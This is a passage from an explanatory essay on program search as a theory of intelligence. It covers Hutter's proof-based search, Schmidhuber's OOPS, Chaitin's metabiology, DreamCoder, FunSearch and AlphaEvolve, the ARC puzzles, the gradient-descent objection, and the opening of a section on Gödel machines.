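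No program can compute these predictions exactly, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print the data later. Suppose a 3-bit program in the example is still running. Its weight is 16/128, more than the other three combined. If it eventually prints the data followed by a 1, the probability of a 0 falls from 67% to 18%. If it runs forever, the probability stays at 67%. Predicting which will happen is an instance of the halting problem, which no procedure solves in general. A computer can run every program for a limited time and count those that have finished. The weights it finds this way only rise as it runs the programs for longer, but there is no general way to compute how far they still are from their true values.

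In his thesis, Legg asked whether the theory lacks good practical versions only because researchers haven't been clever enough to find them. He judged existing attempts to be a "mere shadow" of the theory, and he proved that very general computable predictors face fundamental limits.

### Hutter's search through proofs

Levin search helps little when checking an answer takes as long as finding it. Hutter's example is multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The standard method takes $n^2(2n-1)$ arithmetic steps, and Volker Strassen found a method whose time grows only as $n^{2.81}$. A faster method might exist, but Levin search would have to check candidate products repeatedly, and Hutter knew of no check that was faster than Strassen's method.

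Hutter's algorithm gets round this by looking for proofs about programs. It starts with a program $p^*$ that computes the right function, perhaps slowly, or with a formal definition of that function. Given an input $x$, it does three things at once:

- With 10% of its time, it lists all proofs in a formal system of logic. It looks for proofs that some program $p$ gives the same output as $p^*$ on every input and never takes longer than a time bound $t_p$. It adds each such pair $(p, t_p)$ to a list.
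- With another 10%, it calculates the listed time bounds for the input $x$, dividing the time among them by length as in Levin search. It keeps track of the program with the lowest bound so far.
- With the remaining 80%, it runs that program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting afresh each time and switching whenever a program with a lower bound appears. It stops at the first answer.

The program with the lowest bound is the current program, and the successor rule replaces it only with a program that has a proof of correctness and a better bound on this input. The schedule and the formal system never change, so they belong to the ultimate program. For any program $p$ that has the required proof, the total time is at most

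$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound $t_p(x)$, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on $x$.

The factor of 5 comes from the doubling and the 80%. Once the algorithm has found a program that needs at most $t$ steps, it succeeds no later than the first run of at least $t$ steps. Because the runs double in length, that run is shorter than $2t$, and all the runs together take less than $4t$. They get 80% of the machine's time, so the total is less than $4t/0.8 = 5t$. If a matrix method provably takes at most $d\,n^2 \log n$ steps, Hutter's algorithm would take at most $5d\,n^2 \log n$ plus a constant, even if nobody had yet thought of that method.

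The proof of correctness replaces the check on each answer. Unlike a test, it covers every input, and a machine can verify it step by step. The proof of the time bound lets the algorithm compare candidates before it finishes running them. Manuel Blum proved that for some functions every program has a much faster alternative, so no program is the fastest. Restricting the search to programs with proofs avoids this problem. Hutter's claim does not cover fast, correct programs that lack these proofs, and he says that his theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems.

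The bound is impressive only if one ignores $c_p$ and $d_p$. Hutter estimates that

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(p)+l(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(\mathrm{proof})+1} \cdot O\big(l(\mathrm{proof})^2\big)$$

Here $l(\mathrm{proof})$ is the length of the proof in bits. A proof of 100 bits would be about a dozen characters of ordinary text, far too short to prove anything interesting about a program. Even without the squared factor, $c_p$ would be about $10^{32}$ steps. At a billion steps per second, that is more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. The constant is this large because the search lists proofs blindly, so Hutter suggests that better theorem provers could reduce it.

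Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, notes that the factor of 5 in Hutter's algorithm can be reduced to almost 1, but that the hidden constants may still make the algorithm infeasible. Unlike Hutter's algorithm, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can also rewrite its own proof searcher.

The "shortest" in Hutter's title refers to a consequence of the theorem. Starting the algorithm with the shortest program that provably computes a function gives a combination that is only a fixed amount longer than that program and obeys the same time bound. So one program is nearly the shortest and, for large enough inputs, nearly the fastest. Longer programs can save a fixed number of steps but cannot improve how the time grows.

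The formal system cannot prove that Hutter's algorithm is correct. The algorithm relies on every proof in the system being correct, so proving the algorithm correct would amount to proving the system consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The algorithm would therefore never accept itself as a replacement for $p^*$, although the argument from outside the system shows that it works.

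### Reusing earlier solutions

The proof search does not depend on $x$, so Hutter's algorithm can keep its list from one input to the next and incur $c_p$ only once. It has to start again for a different function. Levin search also starts from nothing on every problem. Schmidhuber designed the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) in 2002 to reuse what it found on earlier tasks.

OOPS writes programs as sequences of instructions and gives each instruction a probability. The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its instructions, and it takes the place of $2^{-l}$. When a program solves a task, OOPS freezes it so that no later program can overwrite it. Later programs can run the frozen code, or copy it and edit the copy. A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that come after it, which alters the search while OOPS is still building the program.

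On a new task, OOPS spends half its time on the most recent successful program and its extensions. It tests these only on the new task, because the frozen program solves the earlier tasks before it reaches any added instructions. OOPS spends the other half on fresh programs, which it tests on all the tasks so far. If the old solutions are useless, it wastes only half its time. Splitting the time, doubling the time limit and resetting the memory between trials each slow the search by a factor of at most 2. OOPS is therefore at most about 8 times slower than an ideal search with the same probabilities, apart from some hardware-dependent overhead.

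Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. Searching through sequences of moves becomes impractical as $n$ grows, but a short recursive program solves every size. It moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it.

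Given only this puzzle, OOPS did not get beyond three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then started it on 30 easier tasks. Task $n$ was to write $n$ 1s followed by $n$ 2s, using a program that also solved all the smaller cases. For the first five tasks OOPS kept extending one increasingly clumsy program. On the sixth, after about seven hours in total, it found a short recursive program that solved all 30.

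OOPS then moved on to the puzzle. It solved the one-disk case almost at once but needed more than a day for the two-disk case. About three days into the experiment, it found a ten-instruction program that solved the three-disk case and turned out to work for any number of disks. The 60 tasks took about four days and 679 billion steps, during which OOPS tested 94 billion beginnings of programs. OOPS spent much of the last day carrying out the solutions, since the 30-disk puzzle alone took 33 billion steps.

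The puzzle solver's first three instructions raise the probabilities of all the instructions that appear in the earlier program, including some needed for recursion. The solver does not call the earlier program itself, which would be no use for moving disks. With these three instructions at the start, the ten-instruction program had a probability of $9.3 \times 10^{-11}$. The seven instructions that move the disks would have had a probability of only $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$ on their own. Schmidhuber estimates that the earlier tasks sped up the search by a factor of about 1,000, so it took days instead of years.

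The experiment shows that an earlier solution can shorten a later search, but Schmidhuber gave OOPS a lot of help. He supplied instructions for moving a disk and for swapping the roles of pegs, raised the probabilities of several useful instructions by hand, and chose training tasks that also called for recursion. OOPS does not generate easier training tasks, and a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer to solve than the final task alone. Finding the useful parts of frozen programs becomes harder as more programs accumulate.

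Search time still grows exponentially with the length of the new code each task requires. Schmidhuber imagines a computer with the mass of the sun that runs at the physical limit of computing speed. In one minute it might find an additional 200-bit program that takes $10^{20}$ steps to run. If the new program needed 300 bits, the search would still fail after centuries.

### Exhaustive, random and directed change

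Chaitin's *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (2010) compares the speed of a search that builds on its current program with one that starts again each time. He calls the field metabiology. An organism in his model is a program that outputs a whole number, and the larger the number, the fitter the organism. A mutation is any program that takes the organism as input and returns a new one, and a mutation of $l$ bits has probability $2^{-l}$. In this loop of proposal and acceptance, mutations are proposed at random, and the mutant replaces the organism if it is fitter.

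The goal is to reach $BB(N)$, the largest number that any program of at most $N$ bits can output. Chaitin counts how many mutations this takes:

| Method | Growth in the number of mutations | For N = 20, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | $2^N$ | 1,048,576 |
| Cumulative random mutation | $N^2(\log N)^{1+\epsilon}$, for any small $\epsilon > 0$ | 400 |
| Directed choice of mutations | $N$ | 20 |

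Mutations that ignore the current organism and write a new one progress at the rate of exhaustive search, because they produce the right $N$-bit program about once in $2^N$ tries.

The faster rates depend on Ω, the probability that a program produced by coin tosses halts. Given the first $N$ binary digits of Ω, we can find out which programs of up to $N$ bits halt by running all programs side by side and adding $2^{-l}$ to a total whenever one of length $l$ halts. Once the total reaches the number given by those digits, no other program of up to $N$ bits can halt, since it would push the total above Ω. By then the number of halted programs is roughly as large as $BB(N)$.

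Chaitin therefore considers organisms that store a lower bound on Ω, wait for the total to reach it, and output the number of programs that have halted. His mutation $M_k$ adds $2^{-k}$ to the bound. If the new bound is still below Ω, the mutant outputs a larger number and replaces the organism. If it is above Ω, the mutant waits forever and fails. Suppose Ω starts with the binary digits 0.101, so it lies between 5/8 and 3/4. Starting from a bound of 0, $M_1$ raises the bound to 1/2 and succeeds. $M_2$ would raise it to 3/4, which is above Ω, so it fails. $M_3$ raises it to 5/8 and succeeds. Each attempt determines one digit of Ω, so applying the mutations in this order takes about $N$ of them.

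Random mutation eventually tries the same mutations in the same order, with many others in between. Describing $M_k$ takes only a little more than $\log_2 k$ bits, so the average wait for it is roughly proportional to $k$. The waits for $M_1$ through $M_N$ add up to roughly $1 + 2 + \dots + N$, which grows as $N^2$. The other mutations do no harm, because an organism is replaced only by a fitter one.

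None of these rates applies to a real computer. The model needs an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, to reject mutants that never halt and mutations that never finish. Even the exhaustive search depends on the oracle, since $BB(N)$ grows faster than any computable function. The model also counts each mutation as one step, however long the organisms take to run. Chaitin considers the use of the oracle for mutations questionable. He has not proved that random mutation must be slower than directed choice.

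A later version removes part of this difficulty by limiting how long programs and mutations may run, so a computer can run them to check whether they halt in time. According to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), Abrahão showed that evolution of this kind should reach $n$ bits of complexity, measured with the time limit, after about $n^2(\log n)^2$ mutations. The advantage of building on earlier programs therefore does not depend entirely on the oracle, but it does require a series of small changes that each increase the score. Chaitin's measure of fitness provides such a series, which is missing from problems that give no credit for partial solutions.

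### What counts as short

In Chaitin's model, the stored lower bound evolves while the code that uses it stays the same. The programming language is so powerful that an organism can keep all its growing complexity in data. To show that the structure of programs can also grow, Chaitin has to switch to a language that has only assignment, adding 1 and loops. Organisms in this version compute functions, and a faster-growing function is fitter. For any function computed with loops nested $n$ deep, some program with loops nested $n+1$ deep computes a faster-growing one, so selection favors deeper nesting.

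The language also determines program length, which sets the shares of time in Levin search and the weights in Solomonoff's method. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through an interpreter, so if the interpreter takes $c$ bits, switching languages makes a program at most $c$ bits longer. That difference hardly matters in theory, but $c$ extra bits multiply the running time of Levin search by $2^c$, which is about $10^{30}$ for an interpreter of only 100 bits.

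Looks and Goertzel argue in *Program Representation for General Intelligence* that the choice of language does not matter with unlimited computing resources but is of paramount importance with limited ones. The language of OOPS, for example, had 73 instructions, and the core of the puzzle solver uses seven of them. If all 73 are equally likely, that core has a probability of about $9 \times 10^{-14}$. With only those seven in the language, the probability is $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, about 13 million times higher. Schmidhuber calculates that OOPS could then solve the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour without first solving easier tasks. The language would no longer be general-purpose, though, and he could choose the seven instructions only because he already knew the solution.

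Looks and Goertzel also explain why program spaces are hard to search. Programs have no obvious maximum size, and they differ greatly in how much time and memory they need. Many programs behave the same way, so a search keeps testing the same behaviour. Programs with similar text can also behave very differently. For example, changing one character can turn a loop that counts to ten into one that never ends. This is a serious problem for any search that improves a program by small edits, because a program's score is then a poor guide to the scores of its neighbours.

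Their remedy is to write programs in a standard form and simplify them by fixed rules. For example, "x and x and y" becomes "x and y". Another kind of rule introduces a new function for a repeated pattern. The list

```
(a + p + q) × r,  (b + p + q) × r,  (c + p + q) × r
```

takes 19 symbols in their notation. If one first defines f(x) = (x + p + q) × r, the list becomes f(a), f(b), f(c), and the total, including the definition, is 15 symbols. Any later program that needs the same pattern is also shorter and therefore easier to find. Frozen programs do much the same for OOPS.

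The evidence for these standard forms is limited. In earlier work on Boolean functions, which combine true and false values, a suitable form made programs with similar texts more likely to behave alike. For more complex programs, Looks and Goertzel expect to need strong assumptions about which problems will come up. The shares of time in Levin search cannot add up to more than 1, so a language that makes some programs shorter leaves less time for others. A good language for search therefore contains knowledge about the problems to be solved. In OOPS that knowledge came from Schmidhuber's choice of instructions and from a few frozen programs, whereas a language model can learn it from a large amount of existing code.

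## Proposing programs with learned models

A language model trained on existing code assigns a probability to every program it could write for a given task. Sampling from it yields candidates that look like programs people write, so the search tries few nonsensical ones. The rest of the successor rule can stay the same.

If the model gives the right program a probability of 1 in 1,000, the search needs 1,000 samples on average to find it. The chance of success is 63% after 1,000 samples and 95% after 3,000. Blind search takes about $2^l$ tries for a program of $l$ bits, or about 1.1 trillion for a 40-bit program. Since 1,000 is close to $2^{10}$, searching with the model takes about as many tries as blind search in a programming language where this program is 10 bits long.

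Each sample takes more computation than a blind try, because a large language model does billions of calculations for every word it writes. In this example, the model still needs less computation in total unless one sample takes more than a billion blind tries' worth. Many different programs usually solve the same task, which also helps, because a sample's chance of success is their combined probability.

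The gain depends on how much the task resembles the training data. Like a programming language, the model can favour some programs only by disfavouring others. If it gives the right 40-bit program a probability of 1 in $10^{15}$, blind search is faster. Using 1% of the tries for blind search would guard against this, but it would help little with long programs, which blind search would never find.

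*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes practical AI as this kind of trade. It starts from AIXI$^{tl}$, a computable version of Hutter's theoretical ideal agent AIXI. Before every action, AIXI$^{tl}$ searches all programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. A practical system would replace this with a heuristic search that works well on average for the goals and environments the agent meets.

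### DreamCoder's growing library

*DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that trains its own proposer as it solves tasks. It repeats a cycle of three phases, which its designers named after waking and sleeping:

1. While awake, DreamCoder tries to solve a batch of tasks. A neural network looks at each task and predicts which program components are likely to be useful, and this prediction guides the candidates it tries.
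2. In one sleep phase, it looks for reusable pieces in the programs that worked and adds them to its library as new components.
3. In the other sleep phase, it retrains the network on "fantasy" programs, which it makes by combining library components at random. Each program comes with the invented task that it solves.

According to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, the network also trains on replays of the real tasks DreamCoder has solved. The review calls earlier searches guided by neural networks "amnesiac" because they kept nothing from one problem to the next.

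DreamCoder's library makes search easier by shortening the programs it has to find. Suppose the language has 20 instructions and a task needs a program of 10, so there are $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion, programs of that length. If the program consists of a four-instruction pattern that occurs twice, plus two other instructions, storing the pattern as a 21st instruction shortens the program to four instructions. There are only $21^4$, or 194,481, programs of that length. However, the new instruction makes programs that don't use the pattern harder to find, because a 10-instruction program is now one of $21^{10}$, about 63% more than before.

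OOPS freezes whole programs and leaves later programs to find the useful parts, whereas DreamCoder extracts the parts and learns when to use them. The fantasies give DreamCoder's network far more training examples than its few real solutions could. But they contain only components already in the library, so they prepare the network for new combinations rather than new components.

DreamCoder's proposer changes every cycle, but the procedure that retrains it stays the same and is part of the ultimate program. Its tasks included standard program synthesis problems, drawing and building. DreamCoder also learned libraries of basic operations for recursive programming, vector algebra and physics.

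### FunSearch

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a pretrained language model with an automatic evaluator because language models often write plausible code that is wrong. FunSearch does not retrain the model.

One of the problems given to FunSearch was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three lie on a line. Lines may wrap around from 2 back to 0. In two dimensions, the largest such set has four of the nine points, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points and $2^{6561}$ possible sets. FunSearch looks for a short program that builds a large set, which works if good sets have a regular structure that a few lines of code can describe.

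FunSearch puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt and asks the model for a new one that combines their ideas. It then runs the new program and stores it with its score. *Materials science in the era of large language models* explains that, for cap sets, the evaluator checks that the set is valid and counts its points. FunSearch also searched for rules for bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must fit into as few boxes as possible. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch improved on the best previously known results for important problems.

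FunSearch needed millions of samples and did not benefit from larger language models. Each program it evolved was a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) can evolve whole files of code, hundreds of lines long and in any language. The user has to supply an evaluation function and a complete starting program, with comments marking the blocks that AlphaEvolve may edit (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The code outside these blocks stays fixed and connects them to the evaluation function. The starting program can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number.

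In each round, AlphaEvolve draws a parent and several other programs from its archive. It builds a prompt from their code and scores, plus any equations or papers the user provided. A language model then writes a list of edits, each giving the exact lines to replace and the new lines. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent, then scores and stores the resulting program. Most proposals come from the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a few from the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro.

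The evaluator can start with easy tests and run those that need more computing only on programs that pass, so AlphaEvolve can use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate one candidate. The evaluator can also score programs on several measures, which Novikov and colleagues found often helped even when they cared about only one. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures have different structures, which gives the model more varied examples to work from. For the same reason, the archive keeps a variety of programs instead of only the highest scorers.

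The evaluator and the loop never change. The proposer can change slightly, because AlphaEvolve can evolve some of the instructions in its own prompts.

The user also decides whether the evolved program outputs a mathematical object directly or searches for one. For many of the mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues gave each search program the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs were good at making large improvements to a random starting point, and later ones at refining a nearly optimal object. The final object often came from several programs run in turn rather than from any single program in the archive.

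The best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The standard method needs 64, and Strassen's method from 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve started from a standard gradient-based program that searches for such methods and improved it over 15 mutations, and the improved program found the new method. The method uses complex numbers but also works for real matrices. The evaluator rounded every number in a candidate method to the nearest whole or half number so that the method would be exact rather than approximate.

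| Matrices | Fewest multiplications known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 by 3 × 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 93 | 93 |

Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied to blocks of a larger matrix, then to blocks of those blocks. A matrix with 4,096 rows can be divided this way six times, which increases the saving to about 12%. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 matrix sizes.

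Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some gains were tiny. In a problem posed by Paul Erdős, the bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that a scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide and that a faster matrix routine cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini generates AlphaEvolve's proposals, so AlphaEvolve helped speed up the training of its own proposer, though that saving does not by itself make the proposals better.

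Outside researchers were cautious at first. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, the mathematician Simon Frieder said AlphaEvolve would probably apply only to the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can pose as problems for code to solve. Huan Sun, an AI researcher, wanted to see tests by a broader community before trusting the results.

### Results from 2026

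Some later results show in more detail what AlphaEvolve contributes. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the upper bound on the exponent ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. For large $n$, the best possible method multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices in roughly $n^\omega$ steps, and nobody knows the value of ω. For a matrix with a million rows, the difference between the two bounds amounts to about 0.2% of the steps, so the improvement is of theoretical interest.

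The bound comes from an optimization problem in which every valid solution proves an upper limit on ω. Dupont and colleagues first reformulated the problem so that gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, could adjust about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000. This lowered the bound by 0.000097. They then used AlphaEvolve to improve the optimization program, which brought the total reduction to 0.000162. About 60% of the improvement came from the reformulation.

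*On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) reports a less successful use of AlphaEvolve, to construct as many ways as possible of dividing certain ordered sets into chains. AlphaEvolve's bounds were weaker than those an earlier paper had already proved, although the mathematicians gave it very little computing power and at most two minutes of running time. They also found it sensitive to the choice of scoring function.

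Choosing a scoring function can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months adjusting their goals as early results revealed constraints they had not thought to state. People do this work, but it is part of the proposal process in a broad sense because the evaluator influences every later prompt.

The largest claims come from Google DeepMind itself. Its *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved two existing models. One now makes 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, and the other, a neural network for planning power grids, finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. The announcement does not report how many other projects failed. Independent tests should now be easier, because Google has sold access to the system since July 2026, according to an update to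 *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

### What the open versions evolve

Other groups have built open-source systems on the same plan. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. With equal budgets, it also beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is weaker evidence because the budgets may have differed.

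Since these systems are open, researchers can examine every step of a search. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems on 16 tasks, with 100 rounds per run. They used a language model to label more than 10,000 edits by type. The most common type changed only numerical settings. Edits that changed the structure of the algorithm were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.5 times higher. The searches also repeated themselves. In the median run, about 30% of the lines added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

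Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of the progress was just tuning. They took programs from the middle of runs, froze the code and let a standard optimizer adjust the numbers, with only 24 evaluations each. Scores rose for 22 of 36 programs. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the full search. On one geometry problem, the full search had reached 0.521, and tuning an earlier program reached 0.886. So on these mathematical tasks, the language model was useful mostly for finding a structure early on, and a method that needs less compute could have done the rest.

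Rerunning the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs, ten times each, almost never reproduced the original program, but the new programs typically recovered about 76% of its score. The model had spread its probability over many programs that did similar things, so which one ended up in the archive was partly due to chance in sampling.

As models improved, system designers could use fewer, larger proposals. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, October 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent with its own computer produces each proposal and can spend up to an hour on a problem.

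| System | One proposal | Proposals per problem |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | A function of at most 10 to 20 lines | Millions |
| AlphaEvolve | Edits to a program of up to hundreds of lines | Thousands |
| Infinity Machine | A solution and notes from an agent's run | About 15 at most |

The systems worked on different problems, so these figures don't measure how much the models improved. They also leave out any search an agent runs while producing a proposal. For example, an Infinity Machine agent can write an exhaustive search, run it for half an hour and submit only the result.

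Ganesan reports four results that beat the published records on open problems in quantum information. For example, the system wrote one quantum state as a sum of 10 simple states, where the best known sum had 12. The project covered 14 problems and cost about $180 in model fees. Ganesan, an independent researcher, ran the system and checked the results himself. He says he also chose the problems, wrote the programs that checked the answers and updated the agents' notes between sessions. In three further runs the system chose its own problem and wrote its own checker, and each time it only tied the existing record.

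### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

A system can be good at a task because it learns quickly or because its designers gave it the answers. François Chollet, an AI researcher, separates the two by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems with the same prior knowledge reach the same score, one after 50 examples and the other after 50 million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

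The definition fits well with the view of intelligence as program search. Skill is a property of the current program $p$, while intelligence is a property of the successor rule $M$, which has to find a good $p$ for a new task from a short record. A table of every answer would be very skilful but would never acquire a new skill.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, traces Chollet's definition to an earlier one by Legg and Hutter, who measure an agent's ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments. Both definitions rely on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. Bennett objects that this makes them subjective. Software $f_1$ does nothing until hardware $f_2$ turns it into behaviour, and the environment $f_3$ determines whether that behaviour succeeds. The outcome is $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, so changing $f_2$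 can change the outcome while $f_1$ stays the same. This objection resembles the problem of what counts as a short program, and it matters less when comparing systems on the same machine and the same tasks, as benchmarks do.

Chollet created the ARC puzzles to test how well a system copes with tasks it has not seen before. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a one-row puzzle in the same style, with numbers for colours:

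```
Example 1:   3 0 0  ->  0 0 3
Example 2:   5 2 0  ->  0 2 5
New input:   0 7 4  ->  ?
```

Chollet favours program synthesis for such puzzles. Two examples are too few to train a neural network from scratch, but they are enough to reject most wrong programs. A program can also combine familiar operations in new ways, and running it on the examples immediately shows whether it fits.

Programs that fit the same examples can give different answers for a new input. "Reverse the row" fits both examples and gives 4 7 0 for the new input. "Sort the row from smallest to largest" also fits both but gives 0 4 7. The examples cannot justify preferring either program, so the search needs another criterion, such as shorter length or higher probability under a learned model. Bennett would prefer the rule that excludes the fewest possibilities while still meeting the requirements. In his experiments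 with binary arithmetic, this preference improved generalisation by 110% to 500% over a preference for simplicity.

### Writing programs and reasoning in text

A language model can also solve the row puzzle without writing code. It might write "the row is reversed" and then answer 4 7 0. A system that synthesizes programs would instead write `return row[::-1]`, run it on both examples and submit its output only if both results were right. An interpreter applies the code exactly, whereas a model that states its rule in text has to apply the rule itself and could make a mistake, especially on a large grid. The advantage of text is that it can express rules that are vague or hard to write as code.

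A score on the puzzles does not distinguish the two methods, since it counts correct answers regardless of how the system found them. A high score from a model that reasons in text is evidence against the claim that the puzzles require explicit program search, but it does not affect Chollet's definition.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between systems that change their own state while in use and systems that only use more computation on an answer. A model that reasons at length about one puzzle and then discards its notes has only used more computation. If it saves a useful routine for later puzzles, the model with that routine is a successor program. The boundary is not sharp, because a model may write a small program while reasoning, run it once and delete it.

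### The objection from gradient descent

Neural networks learned to translate, recognise images and write code through gradient descent, without anyone explicitly searching for a program. This is the most serious objection to the thesis that intelligence is program search. It also applies to the proposers in this section, since the language models in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve learned the same way.

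Gradient descent calculates which way to change a network's adjustable numbers, or weights, instead of proposing candidates and testing them. Take a network with one weight, $w$, that outputs $wx$. For $x = 2$ the correct output is 6. With $w = 1$ the network outputs 2, and its squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error at this point, −16, so the error falls as $w$ rises. Moving $w$ against the slope by a tenth of the slope's size gives 2.6, and the next step gives 2.92, close to the correct value of 3. In a network with a billion weights, one calculation gives all billion slopes and takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. Testing a change to each weight separately would mean running the network a billion times.

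Program text has no slopes. There is nothing halfway between "+" and "×", so a search has to try each and see what happens.

Bennett distinguishes search from approximation. Search constructs a solution within a given structure, as route-planning software does with a map. Its answers are exact and people can check them, but it needs a lot of computation when there are many possibilities, and it makes poor use of hardware that does many calculations at once. Approximation adjusts a model until its outputs are close to the training data. It works well with noise and very large spaces, but it is unreliable, hard to interpret and needs a lot of data. Bennett expects artificial general intelligence to combine the two, as AlphaGo did by using neural networks to judge Go positions and search to explore moves.

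He also claims that models such as GPT-4 will always struggle with novelty, because novel cases by definition have few examples. That prediction is hard to test on later systems, since he counts OpenAI's o3, which reasons in text before it answers, as a hybrid.

AlphaEvolve is also a hybrid. In both of its matrix results, the program it evolved was itself an optimizer that used gradients. In the work on ω, gradient descent adjusted millions of numbers, which no search by trial could have done, and AlphaEvolve changed the surrounding code, where there was no gradient to follow.

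A defender of the thesis can reply that weights are programs too. The network's architecture acts as a fixed interpreter, the weights are the text it runs, and training moves from one text to the next. If $L$ is the error and $\eta$ the step size, gradient descent is the successor rule

$$p(t+1) = p(t) - \eta\,\nabla L(p(t))$$

where $p$ is the list of weights and $\nabla L$ the list of slopes. In its plain form this rule accepts every proposal without a test. The reply is correct, and any network that runs on a computer does compute a computable function.

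But the reply weakens the thesis in the same way as counting an agent's world model as part of its program. The thesis then excludes no learning method, so the success of gradient descent cannot count as evidence for it. The thesis also does not explain why gradient descent succeeds where enumeration fails, because both methods search over programs and only gradient descent uses slopes.

*Paradigms for computation* gives another reason to doubt that "program" is the right word. Wyeth thinks a language model is more like a massive circuit than a Turing machine. A program has a fixed text and handles inputs of any length, whereas a circuit handles only one input size and can simply store the answers. For inputs of 20 bits, a table with 1,048,576 entries can compute any function, even one that no program can compute for inputs of every length. Wyeth accepts that a Turing machine can simulate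 any particular circuit but does not find this a productive way to think about circuits. He suspects that some compact circuits work for reasons that nobody will be able to state or prove concisely. If he is right, people may never understand the weights in the way the word "program" suggests they could.

The thesis is a stronger claim if "program" means explicit code that a system can run, test and edit one part at a time. But it is then false as a general account of intelligence, because the models that propose the code did not learn by searching through code. The new matrix methods support a narrower claim, that explicit search adds something to a trained model when there is a reliable evaluator that takes little compute. The tuning experiments of Pelleriti and colleagues suggest that search often adds less than the final scores imply.

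## Accepting a successor only when it is proved better

Like Hutter's algorithm, the Gödel machine replaces a program only after finding a proof, but it requires a proof for every change it makes to its own code.

Proof covers cases that tests miss. Schmidhuber points out that it also lets an agent compare long-term plans without carrying them out. An agent that collects rewards over its whole life cannot test two such plans, because testing one to the end would use up that life. Proving that one plan earns more can take far less time.

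### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine's memory holds its software $p$, a clock, the latest input and the latest output. The initial software has two components that share the processor. One interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites of $p$ and proofs that they are useful.

The designer supplies a utility function. In Schmidhuber's main example, it is the total reward that the machine can expect from the current time $t$ until the end of its life at time $T$:

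$$u(s, Env) = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of the environment and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$. Searching for proofs leaves less time to earn rewards, so this function accounts for the time the search takes, which Russell and Subramanian's definition of the best program leaves out.

The initial software also contains the axioms from which all proofs start. They are of six kinds:

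| Subject of the axioms | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Unless the program jumps, the instruction pointer rises by 1 each cycle |
| Rewards | A certain input adds 3 to the total reward |
| Environment | Inputs follow one of a given set of probability distributions |
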